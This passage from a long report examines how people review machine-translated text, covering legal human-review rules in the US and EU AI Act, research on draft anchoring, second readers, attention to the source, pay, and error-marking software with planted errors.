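The section sets no test of whether the review worked. The official who judges compliance must give substantial weight to the importance of the health programme and of the communication, and must also consider how effective the provider's written language-access procedures are. A provider would therefore mainly have to show that it has such procedures and that the reviewer was a qualified translator. The section doesn't require a record of what the reviewer changed. An earlier HHS text was slightly stricter. Slator quotes it as allowing automated translation only if a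 qualified translator had checked it for accuracy "and edited it as needed". The current sentence mentions only review, so the duty to correct errors found in review has to come from the general requirement of accuracy.

### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Breaking the rule can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026).

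The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, define human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Fact-checking is the minimum. Spell-checking, correcting grammar, cursory approval and automated review don't qualify. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after a person has signed off the text. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

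One of the Commission's examples of exempt text is a human-reviewed, AI-supported translation of a human-written article. Correcting only the fluency errors in such a translation would presumably not meet the definition, because that is a grammar check. Routing also looks doubtful, because software alone cleared 800 of the 1,000 segments in the invented example, and it would be hard to argue that a person had examined their substance.

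The guidelines require more engagement than the US rule does, but neither measures results. An organisation can support its case with professional standards or a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in June 2026. Signatories to the code commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication, as Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Under the code's first draft, publishers relying on the exemption would keep logs with the reviewer's name and the date of approval, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. DLA Piper expects the exemption to be most useful to organisations that can document a real editorial process. Such a log proves that someone approved the text, but a reviewer could make the same entry without opening the source.

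Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most translation and drafting tools fall outside it. The article requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias and which few laws name so directly. A paragraph in a manual or an hour of training can make overseers aware of this tendency, but the article sets no test of whether they then notice errors. For remote biometric identification, the Act also generally requires two people to verify a match, with logs that identify them.

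Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal was part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and EU lawmakers have since agreed on the package.

### Wikipedia's limit on unedited text

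Wikipedia's translation tool, Content Translation, measures how much of the machine's draft the reviewing editor has left unchanged. It warns the editor about paragraphs that are still mostly machine output, and can block publication if too much of the whole article is unedited. The limits can differ between Wikipedia's language communities. The check takes almost no effort, runs before anyone reads the article, and stops people from publishing a raw draft without looking at it.

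However, the amount of editing is a poor measure of the quality of review. In the earlier draft, "You need not take these tablets before meals", an editor who changes "tablets" to "pills" and "meals" to "eating" has replaced two of the eight words and kept the dangerous error. Changing "need" to "must" corrects the error but replaces only one word, so it scores half as high as the useless edit. Someone in a hurry could also paste in another system's translation, and the differences between the two machine translations would be counted as human work.

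Requiring a minimum amount of editing can also penalise honest reviewers. A careful editor changes very little in a nearly perfect draft and may fall below the minimum, and the easiest way to reach it is to alter correct sentences. The requirement therefore becomes less suitable as drafts improve. The students who corrected the idiomatic French draft would have met many such minimums, yet they barely reduced its errors.

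Logging reviewers' time has a similar weakness, since anyone can leave a document open. Planted errors are harder to game because reviewers don't know where they are, although people will learn to recognise them if they are all of one type. Neither law requires such tests, but a hospital could use them in its defence. The effectiveness of its procedures counts under the US rule, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch is more direct evidence of that than a translator's certificate.

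## Limiting the influence of the machine's draft on the reviewer

Anchoring, which translation researchers often call priming, is a draft's influence on the reviewer's own judgement and wording. A post-editor who would have written "before eating" sees "before meals" in the draft and leaves it. Anchoring can also make "You need not take these tablets" seem like a fair translation of a German sentence that means "You must not take these tablets".

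To measure anchoring, researchers compare post-edited texts with translations that people made without a draft. Anchored texts should be closer to the machine's wording and, because all the post-editors started from the same sentence, closer to each other. Overlap with the draft is weak evidence of anchoring without this comparison, because a translator who had never seen the leaflet's draft might well write "You must not take these tablets before meals", which shares seven of its eight words with the machine's version.

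### Translating with and without a draft

Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, compared post-editing with unaided translation. They recruited 48 self-described professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German, and took 27 English sentences from Wikipedia articles on the 1896 Olympics, the Japanese flag, schizophrenia and the infinite monkey theorem. Each translator worked unaided on a random selection of the sentences. For the rest, the text box already contained a suggestion from Google Translate, which they could edit or delete. A timer submitted whatever was in the box after three minutes without typing, and translators could not return to earlier sentences. Crowd workers then compared the finished translations in pairs, with the English and a reference translation in view, and chose the better one.

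In all three languages, translators were faster with the draft and the crowd workers preferred the results. The evidence on quality was strong for Arabic and French (p < 0.001) and weaker for German (p < 0.05). Green and colleagues give significance tests rather than a percentage of time saved, but they cite a small trial at Adobe in which post-editing cut translation time by 22% to 51%. Translators varied a lot, and six of the 16 German translators were faster on average without the draft.

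To test for priming, Green and colleagues counted the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn Google's suggestion into each finished translation. Post-edited translations differed from the suggestion, but in every language they were closer to it than unaided translations were, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. When translators had a draft, they also typed less, paused for longer and no longer went through distinct phases of reading, drafting and revising.

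The edit count measures how much of the draft survived, which is not quite the same as how much it influenced the translator. A translator who judges the draft acceptable and keeps it to save typing gets the same count as one who can no longer think of an alternative. Any influence did no visible harm on average, since the crowd workers preferred the translations that were closer to the machine's. But they were choosing the better sentence, not counting errors of meaning. Google's system in 2012 was also statistical, and its errors were often easy to see.

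### Traces of the draft in finished texts

Later researchers looked for anchoring in larger collections of text, under the name "post-editese". Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared post-edited, human and raw machine translations in three collections. One measure was vocabulary variety, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. In all six comparisons, human translations scored highest and raw machine output lowest. Post-edited texts scored 1% to 5% below human translations, and raw output 3% to 11% below. The order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech was also closer to the source language in post-edited texts than in human translations.

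Five of these six comparisons are weak. In three, the human translators worked from Czech originals rather than the text the machine translated. In two others, professionals did the post-editing, but volunteers may have done the unaided translation. The sixth, on Chinese–English news, used professionals for both tasks. Its post-edited texts again had a less varied vocabulary, by almost 5%, so the finding doesn't depend on the weaker comparisons.

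Toral cites two studies, in which several people worked on the same source text, as evidence that post-editing makes different translators' versions more alike. Carl and Schaeffer found that post-edited versions were more literal than unaided translations and varied less in word choice, and Bangalore and colleagues found that they varied less in sentence structure.

Other results seem to conflict with these. In *Translationese and post-editese* (Daems, De Clercq and Macken, 2017), neither students and colleagues nor a program using 55 linguistic features could pick out the post-edited texts among English–Dutch news translations. This is compatible with Toral's figures, because an average difference of a few per cent in vocabulary is far too small to identify a single text. Castilho, Resende and Mitkov (2019) found traces of the draft only in certain kinds of text and mainly after light post-editing,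 perhaps because light post-editors leave more of the draft alone. Schumacher (2025) found that students' post-edited French was less varied and closer to English sentence structure than their unaided translations, but no different in average sentence length or in the proportion of content words such as nouns and verbs. Toral had found a lower proportion of content words in post-edited texts.

The best evidence on working professionals comes from Volkart and Bouillon (2024), in *Post-editors as Gatekeepers of Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*. They collected French translations from the European Investment Bank, a sports organisation and an insurance company. Because the human and post-edited translations had different source texts, they needed a measure that takes the source into account, and used the entropy of each source word's translations:

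H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of occurrences that translators translate in a particular way. H is 0 if everyone always uses the same French word, 1 if they use two words equally often, and 2 if they use four equally often. For the English noun "impact" at the sports organisation, H was 2.84 in human translations, 2.79 in post-edited ones and 0.24 in raw machine output.

Averaged over all content words, post-edited texts scored about 8% below human translations at two of the organisations and 1.5% below at the bank, where the difference was not significant. Raw output was 22% to 26% lower. The organisations hadn't kept the original drafts, so Volkart and Bouillon had to generate that output themselves with DeepL. The post-editors probably restored a lot of variety, but the exact amount is therefore unknown. The results on sentence structure were mixed, and at the bank post-editors departed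 from the English word order more than unaided translators did.

Newer systems still produce fairly similar drafts. In *Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*, Volkart and Bouillon (2026) compared English–French output from 2024 and 2026 and found the neural system's style had stayed the same. A version based on a language model had a slightly more varied vocabulary, but it still overused the most common translations and followed the source's sentence structure about as closely as the neural system did.

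### Harmless and harmful anchoring

Most of what these measures detect is harmless. If a reviewer keeps acceptable wording that they would not have chosen, the reader loses at most some variety. Monotony weakens advertising copy, but using the same word for "tablet" throughout a medicine leaflet helps the reader. Toral accepts that technical texts need consistency, and none of the three collections contained such texts.

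Anchoring is harmful when the reviewer keeps a wrong meaning that they would have got right without the draft. Similarity scores are almost useless for detecting this, because one word can reverse the meaning of an otherwise identical sentence. A better measure is the share of post-editors who end up with a particular error minus the share of unaided translators who make it. If 40% of post-editors leave "need not" in the leaflet and 15% of unaided translators make the same mistake, the draft accounts for 25 percentage points. The result can also be negative, because a draft will sometimes lead a reviewer to the right meaning of a phrase they would have misread. This may be part of the reason Green's translators did better with a draft.

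The subtraction matters because people and machines tend to have trouble with the same words. In *Machine translation errors and the translation process*, Carl and Toledo Báez had eight professionals mark the errors in Spanish machine translations of six short English texts, then looked at recordings of people translating the same texts. People spent longer reading the English words where the machine had made clear accuracy errors, even when they had no draft. So did people translating into quite different languages, such as Japanese and Hindi. Fluency errors were not linked to reading time. Carl and Toledo Báez suggest that words with many possible translations are hard for both people and machines. Some of the errors that post-editors leave in are therefore mistakes they would have made anyway.

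In the studies of catch rates, Yamada's students might well have mistranslated "turned to" on their own, so the draft may not have caused that error. The French draft that omitted the word "European" is a clearer case of harmful anchoring. The word is not difficult, and it is hard to believe that half of a group of master's students would have left it out of their own translations.

Scourneau and De Faria Pires also have unusually clean evidence of anchoring in general, because they assigned the two French drafts at random. Vocabulary was 5.6% more varied in the idiomatic draft than in the plain one, and 5.5% more varied in the texts that students produced from it. The students made about 20 to 35 changes to a text of about 600 words, so they could hardly have altered the vocabulary much. Editing reduced the difference in sentence structure more. On one measure, the idiomatic draft was 13%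 further from the English than the plain one, but after editing the gap was 3%, which is no longer significant.

### Second readers at the European Commission

A second reader is the obvious safeguard against a draft that misleads the first reviewer. In *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019) studied this arrangement in the German department of the European Commission's translation service by comparing neural drafts with the post-edited versions and the second readers' corrections. As described earlier, second readers tended to correct the same types of error in the same sentences as the post-editors. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the machine's output was priming the Commission's experts. In a shorter account of the project, Vardaro and colleagues refer more neutrally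 to "a certain transitivity" between the system and the post-editors.

This pattern looks more like partial repair, such as replacing "need not" with "should not", than priming. In its simplest form, anchoring makes a reviewer leave an error alone, but here the post-editor noticed something and changed it, and the sentence still needed work. Hard sentences would produce the same pattern. The machine may get several terms wrong in a sentence full of legal terms, and the post-editor may fix two and miss the third, or replace one wrong term with another. In matters of style, the second reader may have had different tastes.

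Priming could still be involved if post-editors made timid repairs because the machine's sentence shaped their thinking. One could investigate this by checking whether the words that the second reader removed came from the machine's draft or from the post-editor. Any that came from the draft were left in by the post-editor through anchoring or oversight, while any that the post-editor wrote were faulty repairs. It would also help to know how often second readers correct the same types of error in sentences that a colleague translated without a draft. The Commission's pattern shows that second readers are useful, but it is weak evidence about why the errors remained.

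### Why two readers are not independent

Suppose each of two readers has a catch rate of 0.7, and so misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors. If the misses are correlated, with a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each reader misses. With r = 0.5 this gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%, more than twice as many.

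| Correlation between misses | Errors that both readers miss | Remaining from a draft with 20 errors | Share of the first reader's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.8 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 3.1 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 3.9 | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 6 | 0% |

Misses can be correlated even if neither reader influences the other, because some errors are harder to catch than others. If both readers catch 95% of one half of the errors and 45% of the other half, each catches 70% overall, but both miss about 15%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. Anchoring adds to this, since a fluent but wrong phrase that got past the first reader reads just as fluently to the second. The second reader may also relax because a colleague has already checked the text.

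The 0.5 is only an illustration, but an organisation can estimate its own figure by planting errors in drafts and having two reviewers check the same drafts separately. If each reviewer misses 30 of 100 planted errors, including 20 that both miss, the correlation between their misses is (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.5.

Zouhar and colleagues had other professionals correct the post-edited English–Czech texts in a second round. On a scale where 1 means identical, the post-edited texts had an average similarity of 0.73 to what the post-editors had received. The similarity between the first-round and second-round texts was 0.93. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the first pass resolves most errors and that further passes bring diminishing returns.

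They may be right, but the similarity score compares strings of characters, and a change from "need" to "must" hardly affects it. Their severity ratings can't settle the question either, because the second readers assigned them while correcting the texts, so an error that both readers missed isn't counted.

The experiment also included some machine output that no post-editor had touched. Second readers rated it the worst of all the texts but changed it very little, leaving a similarity of 0.92. First-round post-editors had changed the same system's output considerably more, to 0.80, and had spent about 8 seconds per word on it, compared with 4 in the second round. Second readers were told to fix only true errors and leave matters of taste alone, which explains part of the gap. They may also have repaired the worst errors with small edits. But they had been warned that some texts might be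 raw machine output, and they still changed it less than they changed an unedited human translation (0.87), which they had rated as better. If a first reviewer approves a draft without reading it, a second reader who expects only to polish it may not make up for that.

### Remedies

Evidence for the remedies is mostly indirect, and each has a cost.

**Withholding the draft on hard passages** removes anchoring completely and need not be slow. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, translating from scratch took 6.0 seconds per word, compared with an average of 5.7 across all the texts. But second readers rated the results slightly worse than average, with an error severity of 0.61 per sentence compared with 0.51, and in Green's experiment people translated less well without a draft. If a passage is hard because a word is ambiguous, the translator may make the same mistake as the machine even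 without seeing its draft. Withholding the draft probably works best where the machine makes errors that a person wouldn't, such as dropping a word or losing a negation.

Reviewers can write their own version before they see the machine's draft. A reviewer who has already written "must not" will notice "need not" in the draft. Doing this for a whole text is slow. If comparing the two versions takes as long as the second round did in the Czech experiment, about 3.4 seconds per word, the total comes to 9.4 seconds per word, two thirds more than ordinary post-editing. It is quicker to write down only the facts that matter, such as the dose and whether the sentence permits or forbids something. Unlike a rule about reading order, this commits the reviewer to an answer. A milder option is to show the draft beside an empty text box instead of inside the box. Green and colleagues recommend something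 like this, because several of their translators had pasted the suggestion elsewhere and used only parts of it. They did not test whether it reduces errors.

**Showing several drafts side by side** lets the reviewer concentrate on the places where they differ. Anyone who had seen both French drafts of the editorial would have found "European" in one and not in the other. But most differences between two good drafts are harmless, and the reviewer has to read them all. Agreement between drafts is also weak reassurance when the systems have trouble with the same words. The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Koehn, which Green and colleagues summarise. Ten students translated from English into French unaided, by post-editing, or with one of three kinds of interactive help. All four kinds of assistance made the students faster and improved their translations, but the interactive ones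 had no advantage over an ordinary draft.

Hiding the machine's draft from a second reader achieves little, because most of its wording is still in the post-edited text. To avoid the draft's influence, the second reader has to translate the passage from the source, or write down what the source says, before looking at the post-edited version. This also removes any deference to the first reader. Both readers can still be misled by the same difficulties in the passage, so their errors will be less correlated but not independent.

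Even a large drop in the correlation may prevent fewer missed errors than better reading would. In the example above, cutting the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the share of errors that both readers miss from 19.5% to 15.3%. Raising both catch rates from 0.7 to 0.8, with the correlation still at 0.5, reduces it to 12%. An independent second translation therefore makes most sense for the few sentences where a mistake could do serious harm, such as the one about when to take the tablets.

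## Keeping the reviewer's attention on the source

A reviewer has to read the source text to find an accuracy error, but the finished translation does not show whether they did. A reviewer who compares every sentence with the source and finds nothing to change hands in the same text as one who reads only the draft and changes nothing. Researchers therefore record reviewers at work to find out what they look at.

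### What eye tracking and keystroke logs show

An eye tracker estimates where on the screen a person is looking, often 60 times a second or more. Software groups these measurements into fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, and researchers count how many fall on the source and how many on the draft. A keystroke log records every key press and its time, which shows what a reviewer changed, in what order and after how long a pause. The eye tracker shows where the reviewer looked during the pause, but neither shows whether the reviewer understood the words.

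Moorkens's *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation* describes an experiment in Brazil in which 33 translation students post-edited two Wikipedia texts from English into Portuguese. In the ten best recordings, 79% of fixations were on the draft. The students also typed in the draft, so this figure alone doesn't prove that they neglected the source. Nitzke and Oster's comparison with unaided translation, which Moorkens summarises, is more informative. They found that people looked at the translation in much the same way in both tasks but gave the source far less attention when post-editing, especially in specialised texts.

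*A translation robot for each translator?* (Daems, 2016) also found that students and professionals working from English into Dutch looked mainly at the translation. The students looked at the translation more often when post-editing than when translating unaided, while the professionals' habits hardly changed. The professionals also made fewer accuracy errors, although overall quality was similar. Their more consistent reading habits may have helped, but they may simply have understood English better.

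The Brazilian students post-edited one of their two texts with a green, amber or red mark beside each segment, showing how much editing experienced staff thought it needed. Some students never looked at the source when the mark was green. The mark was a weak reason to skip it, since the six raters agreed completely on only 13 of the 80 segments.

### Showing the source first

If reviewers neglect the source, an obvious remedy is to put it in front of them. Volkart, Girletti and colleagues tested this in *Source or Target First?* with 20 master's students in Geneva who had little or no practice in post-editing. The students corrected a machine translation of an English magazine article of about 540 words. Twelve worked on a French draft and eight on an Italian one. A translation professor for each language had marked the errors, 52 in the French draft and 42 in the Italian.

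For half of the article, the screen showed each source segment first, and students had to click to see the draft. For the other half, it showed the draft first, and they had to click to see the source. One group started with the source-first half and the other with the draft-first half. Volkart and colleagues did not tell the students what to read first or what the purpose of the experiment was.

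| | Source shown first | Draft shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Time per source word | 6.6 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Share of marked errors corrected | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Changes to correct wording, per 100 words | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Time before revealing the other text, per segment | 4.2 seconds | 57.8 seconds |

The order made no significant difference to the time students took or to the share of errors they corrected. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on errors runs from about 5 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so a modest benefit is possible. When students saw the source first, they made significantly more changes to wording that was already correct, about four more over the whole article. They apparently felt a little freer to depart from the draft.

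The reading times show how little some students relied on the source. With only the source on screen, they took 4.2 seconds to ask for the draft, which is normal reading speed for a segment of about 17 to 21 words. With only the draft on screen, they took almost a minute to ask for the source. That was roughly half their total time on the segment, which averaged 6.4 seconds per word. Screen recordings showed that most of them looked things up or edited the draft before seeing the source, and some finished the segment before seeing it.

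Showing the source first got students to read it once, but they may not have compared it with the draft. A reviewer can read *Sie dürfen diese Tabletten nicht vor dem Essen einnehmen*, reveal the draft, see good English about tablets and meals, and move on without noticing that "must not" has become "need not". Or the students may have compared the texts and still failed to recognise half of the errors. The share of errors corrected is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

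Having both texts in mind at once may matter more than the order in which they are read. Volkart and colleagues cite a study by Ciobanu, Ragni and Secară in which revisers heard a synthetic voice read the source segment while they worked on the translation. They revised better, particularly when correcting accuracy errors. This is the most encouraging result on how to present the source, although it concerns revision rather than post-editing.

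Professionals describe more careful habits than the Geneva students showed. Girletti (2022), in *Working with Pre-translated Texts*, surveyed 86 in-house linguists at 23 Swiss companies. About 55% said they post-edited segment by segment starting with the source, and 34% said they started with the draft. If order matters as little as it did in Geneva, this difference is not very important. More worryingly, five respondents said they read the whole draft and turned to the source only when something seemed wrong. Girletti calls this dangerous because neural systems often leave things out.

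### Why attention drifts from the source

A readable draft seems complete, so the reviewer sees little reason to look at the source. The evidence comes from translation. The Geneva students left the source hidden even though their session lasted only about an hour and the French draft had roughly one marked error in every ten words. Long hours and a shortage of errors therefore can't explain their behaviour.

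*Association Between Machine Translation Post-Editing and Post-Editors' Cognition* (2026), which combines 19 eye-tracking studies with 492 participants, suggests that when a draft primes the reviewer, it makes the text easier to process and may lower vigilance. The analysis did not test this theory. Its method of converting results kept the size of each effect but not its direction, so the combined figure cannot show whether attention rose or fell. The analysis also used only the first measurement from any study that followed people over time, so it cannot support conclusions about tiredness.

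**Tiredness over a session** has better support in psychology. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was interested in radar operators, showed that people watching a display for occasional signals miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half-hour. But post-editors set their own pace and keep typing, which may help them stay alert.

Translation researchers have little direct evidence on how tiredness affects post-editing. In Geneva, students corrected 7.6 percentage points more of the errors in the second half of the article than in the first, the opposite of what tiredness would cause, but the second half may have been easier. In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation*, Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues (2019) had four translators at a Swiss bank work on four texts for an hour each. All four were 15% to 39% slower in the last hour than in the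 third, whether or not they had a machine draft. Two experts' ratings of the quality of their work did not fall. Everyone took the texts in the same order, so a difficult last text could have caused the slowdown.

When **errors are rare**, reviewers can stop expecting them. The evidence for this comes entirely from psychology. In laboratory searches, including simulated baggage screening by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people miss a much larger share of targets when 1% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and are more willing to decide that nothing is there.

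The post-editing experiments described so far provide little evidence on whether reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, because their drafts were full of them. Reviewers of a good modern draft may go through dozens of segments that contain no serious mistake, which makes their task closer to baggage screening. Researchers could test the effect by putting the same ten errors into two versions of a long text, one otherwise clean and the other with many additional errors, and checking whether reviewers of the cleaner version miss more of the ten.

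A manager needs to know why a reviewer is missing errors, because a break may help a tired reviewer but will not make errors more common or a fluent draft less convincing. Planting errors in the drafts can help identify the cause. Tired reviewers should miss more errors late in a session, including easy ones. Reviewers who trust a draft because it reads well should miss accuracy errors in fluent sentences from the first page, but still notice bad grammar. Reviewers who have stopped expecting errors should catch more after finding several in quick succession.

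### How pay affects the time for checking

Even an alert reviewer needs enough time to read both texts, and how much time freelancers have depends partly on how clients pay them. In *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland. Most (59 of 81 in Belgium and 76 of 94 in Switzerland) thought an hourly rate suited post-editing best. But agencies paid by the source word in 63 of the 79 agency arrangements that Belgian respondents described. Swiss freelancers who post-edited directly for clients charged by the hour more often, in 44 of 62 cases.

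Payment by the word rewards speed, because a reviewer who spends ten more minutes checking figures against the source earns nothing extra. An hourly rate pays for that checking, but it also pays for time spent polishing sentences that were already good enough.

Some companies pay reviewers by edit distance, the number of characters they changed. This is the worst method for accuracy because, like Wikipedia's limit on unedited text, it rewards changes whether or not they correct anything. A reviewer earns nothing for carefully confirming that a sentence is right. Slator's *Eye Tracking in Machine Translation* lists these and other pricing methods and concludes that none accounts for actual effort, although an hourly rate at least pays for reading.

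Pay rates also push post-editors to work faster. Belgian agencies paid an average of about €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, often before further discounts. At those rates, a post-editor has to work 67% faster than a translator to earn the same per hour.

### Measured speed gains

*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) has the largest set of figures on speed, covering 90 million words by 879 freelance linguists at one agency, TranslateMedia, between January 2019 and June 2021. On average, post-editing was 66% faster than translation without a machine draft, almost exactly enough to make up for the Belgian discount.

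The average speed gain varied widely between languages. Post-editing was 130% faster from English into French, but 7% slower from English into Swedish. A Swedish post-editor paid at the Belgian rates would earn about 44% less per hour than a translator. The agency also chose which texts to post-edit, typically well-structured and often repetitive ones, so the machine draft may not account for the whole gain.

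Läubli and colleagues compared translation with and without machine drafts on the same texts. With the drafts, the bank's translators were 60% faster into French and 9% faster into Italian, and the experts rated the results as equally good or slightly better. One of the two Italian translators was 8% slower with the drafts and had the highest average score of the four translators, which suggests that a careful worker may save little time.

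At TranslateMedia, second readers also worked 38% faster on post-edited texts than on human translations, although the agency paid them the same and asked for the same standard. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have needed fewer corrections, or that some second readers took the work less seriously. In a quarter of these jobs, the second reader covered more than about 5,540 source words an hour. Reading both the source and the translation at that speed means reading about 185 words a minute, close to the lower end of ordinary reading speed, with almost no time left to think or make corrections. Some of the logged speeds are wrong, for instance because people worked offline, but it is hard to believe that all of these jobs included a full comparison with the source.

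### Why better drafts save less time than expected

The evidence does not show that a client who buys a better translation system can shorten deadlines or cut rates in proportion. Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund (2024) had 25 professionals and 27 students post-edit neural and statistical drafts from English into Spanish and found no significant difference in time between the two systems. Zouhar and colleagues likewise found no straightforward relation between system quality and post-editing time. Terribile found no strong correlation between edit distance and speed, so the number of changes is not a good guide to post-editing time either.

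One likely reason is that comparing the texts takes about as long whether or not the draft is right. Suppose a reviewer needs 60 minutes to compare 1,000 words with the source, plus one minute for each of 40 corrections, or 100 minutes in all. A new system that halves the number of corrections saves 20 minutes. If the client responds by halving the time allowed, the reviewer has 50 minutes, which is less than the comparison alone takes. A hurried reviewer will probably cut the comparison rather than the corrections, because only the corrections are visible in the finished text.

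### Do faster reviewers miss more?

There is little evidence that post-editors who take longer produce better translations. Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I*, compared the time trainees took with the errors in their finished texts. In one comparison, time had no significant relation to quality or to any type of error. In another, post-editors who took longer made fewer terminology errors, but most of the other correlations were not significant. When researchers test many correlations, one or two will often be significant by chance.

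The bank translators' results are similarly inconclusive. The fastest of their 16 one-hour sessions, at 1,237 words an hour, received the lowest quality score. Across the other 15 sessions, speed and quality were practically unrelated. Daems also found that translators who spent longer consulting dictionaries and websites did not produce better texts overall.

These studies compare people who chose their own pace, so they don't show what happens when a manager makes the same person work faster. A skilled reviewer may be both quick and accurate, while a struggling one may be slow and still miss errors. To test the effect of time pressure, an organisation would have to give its reviewers comparable texts with planted errors, randomly assign normal or short deadlines, and compare the catch rates. A reviewer's natural speed is poor evidence of carelessness, but until someone runs this test, it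 would be unwise to assume that tighter deadlines are harmless.

### Practices for keeping attention on the source

Regular breaks take little time, and research on vigilance gives good reason to schedule them. Läubli and colleagues gave their translators ten minutes after each hour of work and half an hour in the middle of the experiment. Since everyone had the same schedule, the results do not show whether the breaks helped or whether shorter sessions would have been better. An organisation can look for signs of tiredness in its reviewers by comparing the share of planted errors they catch early and late in a session. This comparison also needs several hundred planted errors, so the organisation would have to combine results from many reviewers.

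Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because they make errors more common and give people a reason to keep looking. Airport security services do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Sarti and colleagues planted errors in translations to measure what editors caught, but did not test whether the planted errors made editors more attentive. Reviewers would probably need prompt feedback on what they missed, and the planted errors would have to include some that change the meaning but still read fluently.

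In the Geneva experiment, students could reveal the source and still ignore it. Forcing reviewers to compare particular details addresses this weakness. Many translation programs already flag numbers that differ between the two texts. For names and negations, the software could leave a gap in the draft for the reviewer to fill in, such as "You ___ take these tablets before meals", which nobody could complete reliably without reading the German source.

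None of the translation studies described here tested such gaps, and the gaps could make reviewers less careful with the rest of the text. A reviewer who has filled in "must not" may assume that the rest of the sentence is correct and overlook "before" where the source has "after". A hospital that wanted to try the method could start with its medicine leaflets, plant some errors in the gapped details and others in the surrounding words, and check that the gaps did not make reviewers less careful with those words.

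## Marking suspected errors for the reviewer

Gaps in the draft point reviewers to details that an organisation has chosen in advance. Software can also predict which words are wrong and colour them. This is word-level quality estimation, a finer version of the scores used to decide which segments a person reads. If the software coloured "need not" in the leaflet, the reviewer would have a reason to check the German.

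### How software finds suspect words

One method is to train a model on machine translations in which experts have marked the errors and rated how serious each one is. The model learns to predict which words an expert would mark in a new draft. xCOMET, a widely used model of this kind, also predicts the severity of each error.

Another method uses the translation model's own uncertainty and needs no human marks. A translation model gives each possible next word a probability. Sarti and colleagues calculated these probabilities ten times for the same draft, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and marked words whose probability varied a lot between runs. Such methods can miss errors that the model makes consistently. *SpanUQ* (2026), which deals with uncertainty in text from language models, warns that uncertainty measures based on consistency are lowest on confident mistakes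 that a model repeats. If the model strongly favours an incorrect "need not" on every run, the reviewer sees no mark.

Precision and recall apply to marked words as they do to whole segments. If a draft has 8 errors and the software marks 12 places, 6 of which are errors, the software's precision is 6 ÷ 12 = 50% and its recall is 6 ÷ 8 = 75%. Low precision wastes the reviewer's time, and low recall leaves errors unmarked. Marking more words usually raises recall and lowers precision.

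Real software does worse than this example. Sarti and colleagues compared the software's marks with edits by translators who had not seen the marks, because people who see a mark may edit the word for that reason alone. These translators changed only 11% to 28% of the marked characters, and the marks covered 24% to 37% of the characters they changed. These figures somewhat understate the software's accuracy, since translators also change acceptable wording and overlook errors.

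### Planted errors with and without marks

Sarti and colleagues' experiment involved 42 professionals. In the main task, 24 of them post-edited the same 325 segments from biomedical abstracts and social media posts, 12 working into Italian and 12 into Dutch. In each language, three translators saw no marks, three saw marks from xCOMET, three saw marks based on the translation model's uncertainty, and three saw marks based on human edits. For the human-based marks, three other translators had already corrected the drafts, and the researchers marked whatever at least two of them had changed. This condition shows roughly what much better software could achieve.

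No kind of mark made translators consistently faster. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the translators who had marks were slower with them, and some took twice as long as they later did without marks. But the same proportion were faster with marks on social media posts. Average quality scores hardly differed.

By contrast, translators edited 44% of the 13 planted errors without marks and 60% to 63% with marks, a gain of 16 to 19 percentage points, or roughly 40% more errors. Sarti and colleagues report the gain as "16-20%", but their detailed results show that these are percentage points.

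| | No marks | Marks from human edits | Uncertainty marks | xCOMET marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that had a mark | none | 65% | 100% | 62% |
| Planted errors edited | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Of these, the 4 corrupted acronyms | 4% | 46% | 38% | 29% |
| Of these, the 9 other errors | 61% | 70% | 70% | 74% |
| Major errors in finished text, Italian | 19 | 6 | 42 | 28 |
| Major errors in finished text, Dutch | 24 | 32 | 18 | 30 |

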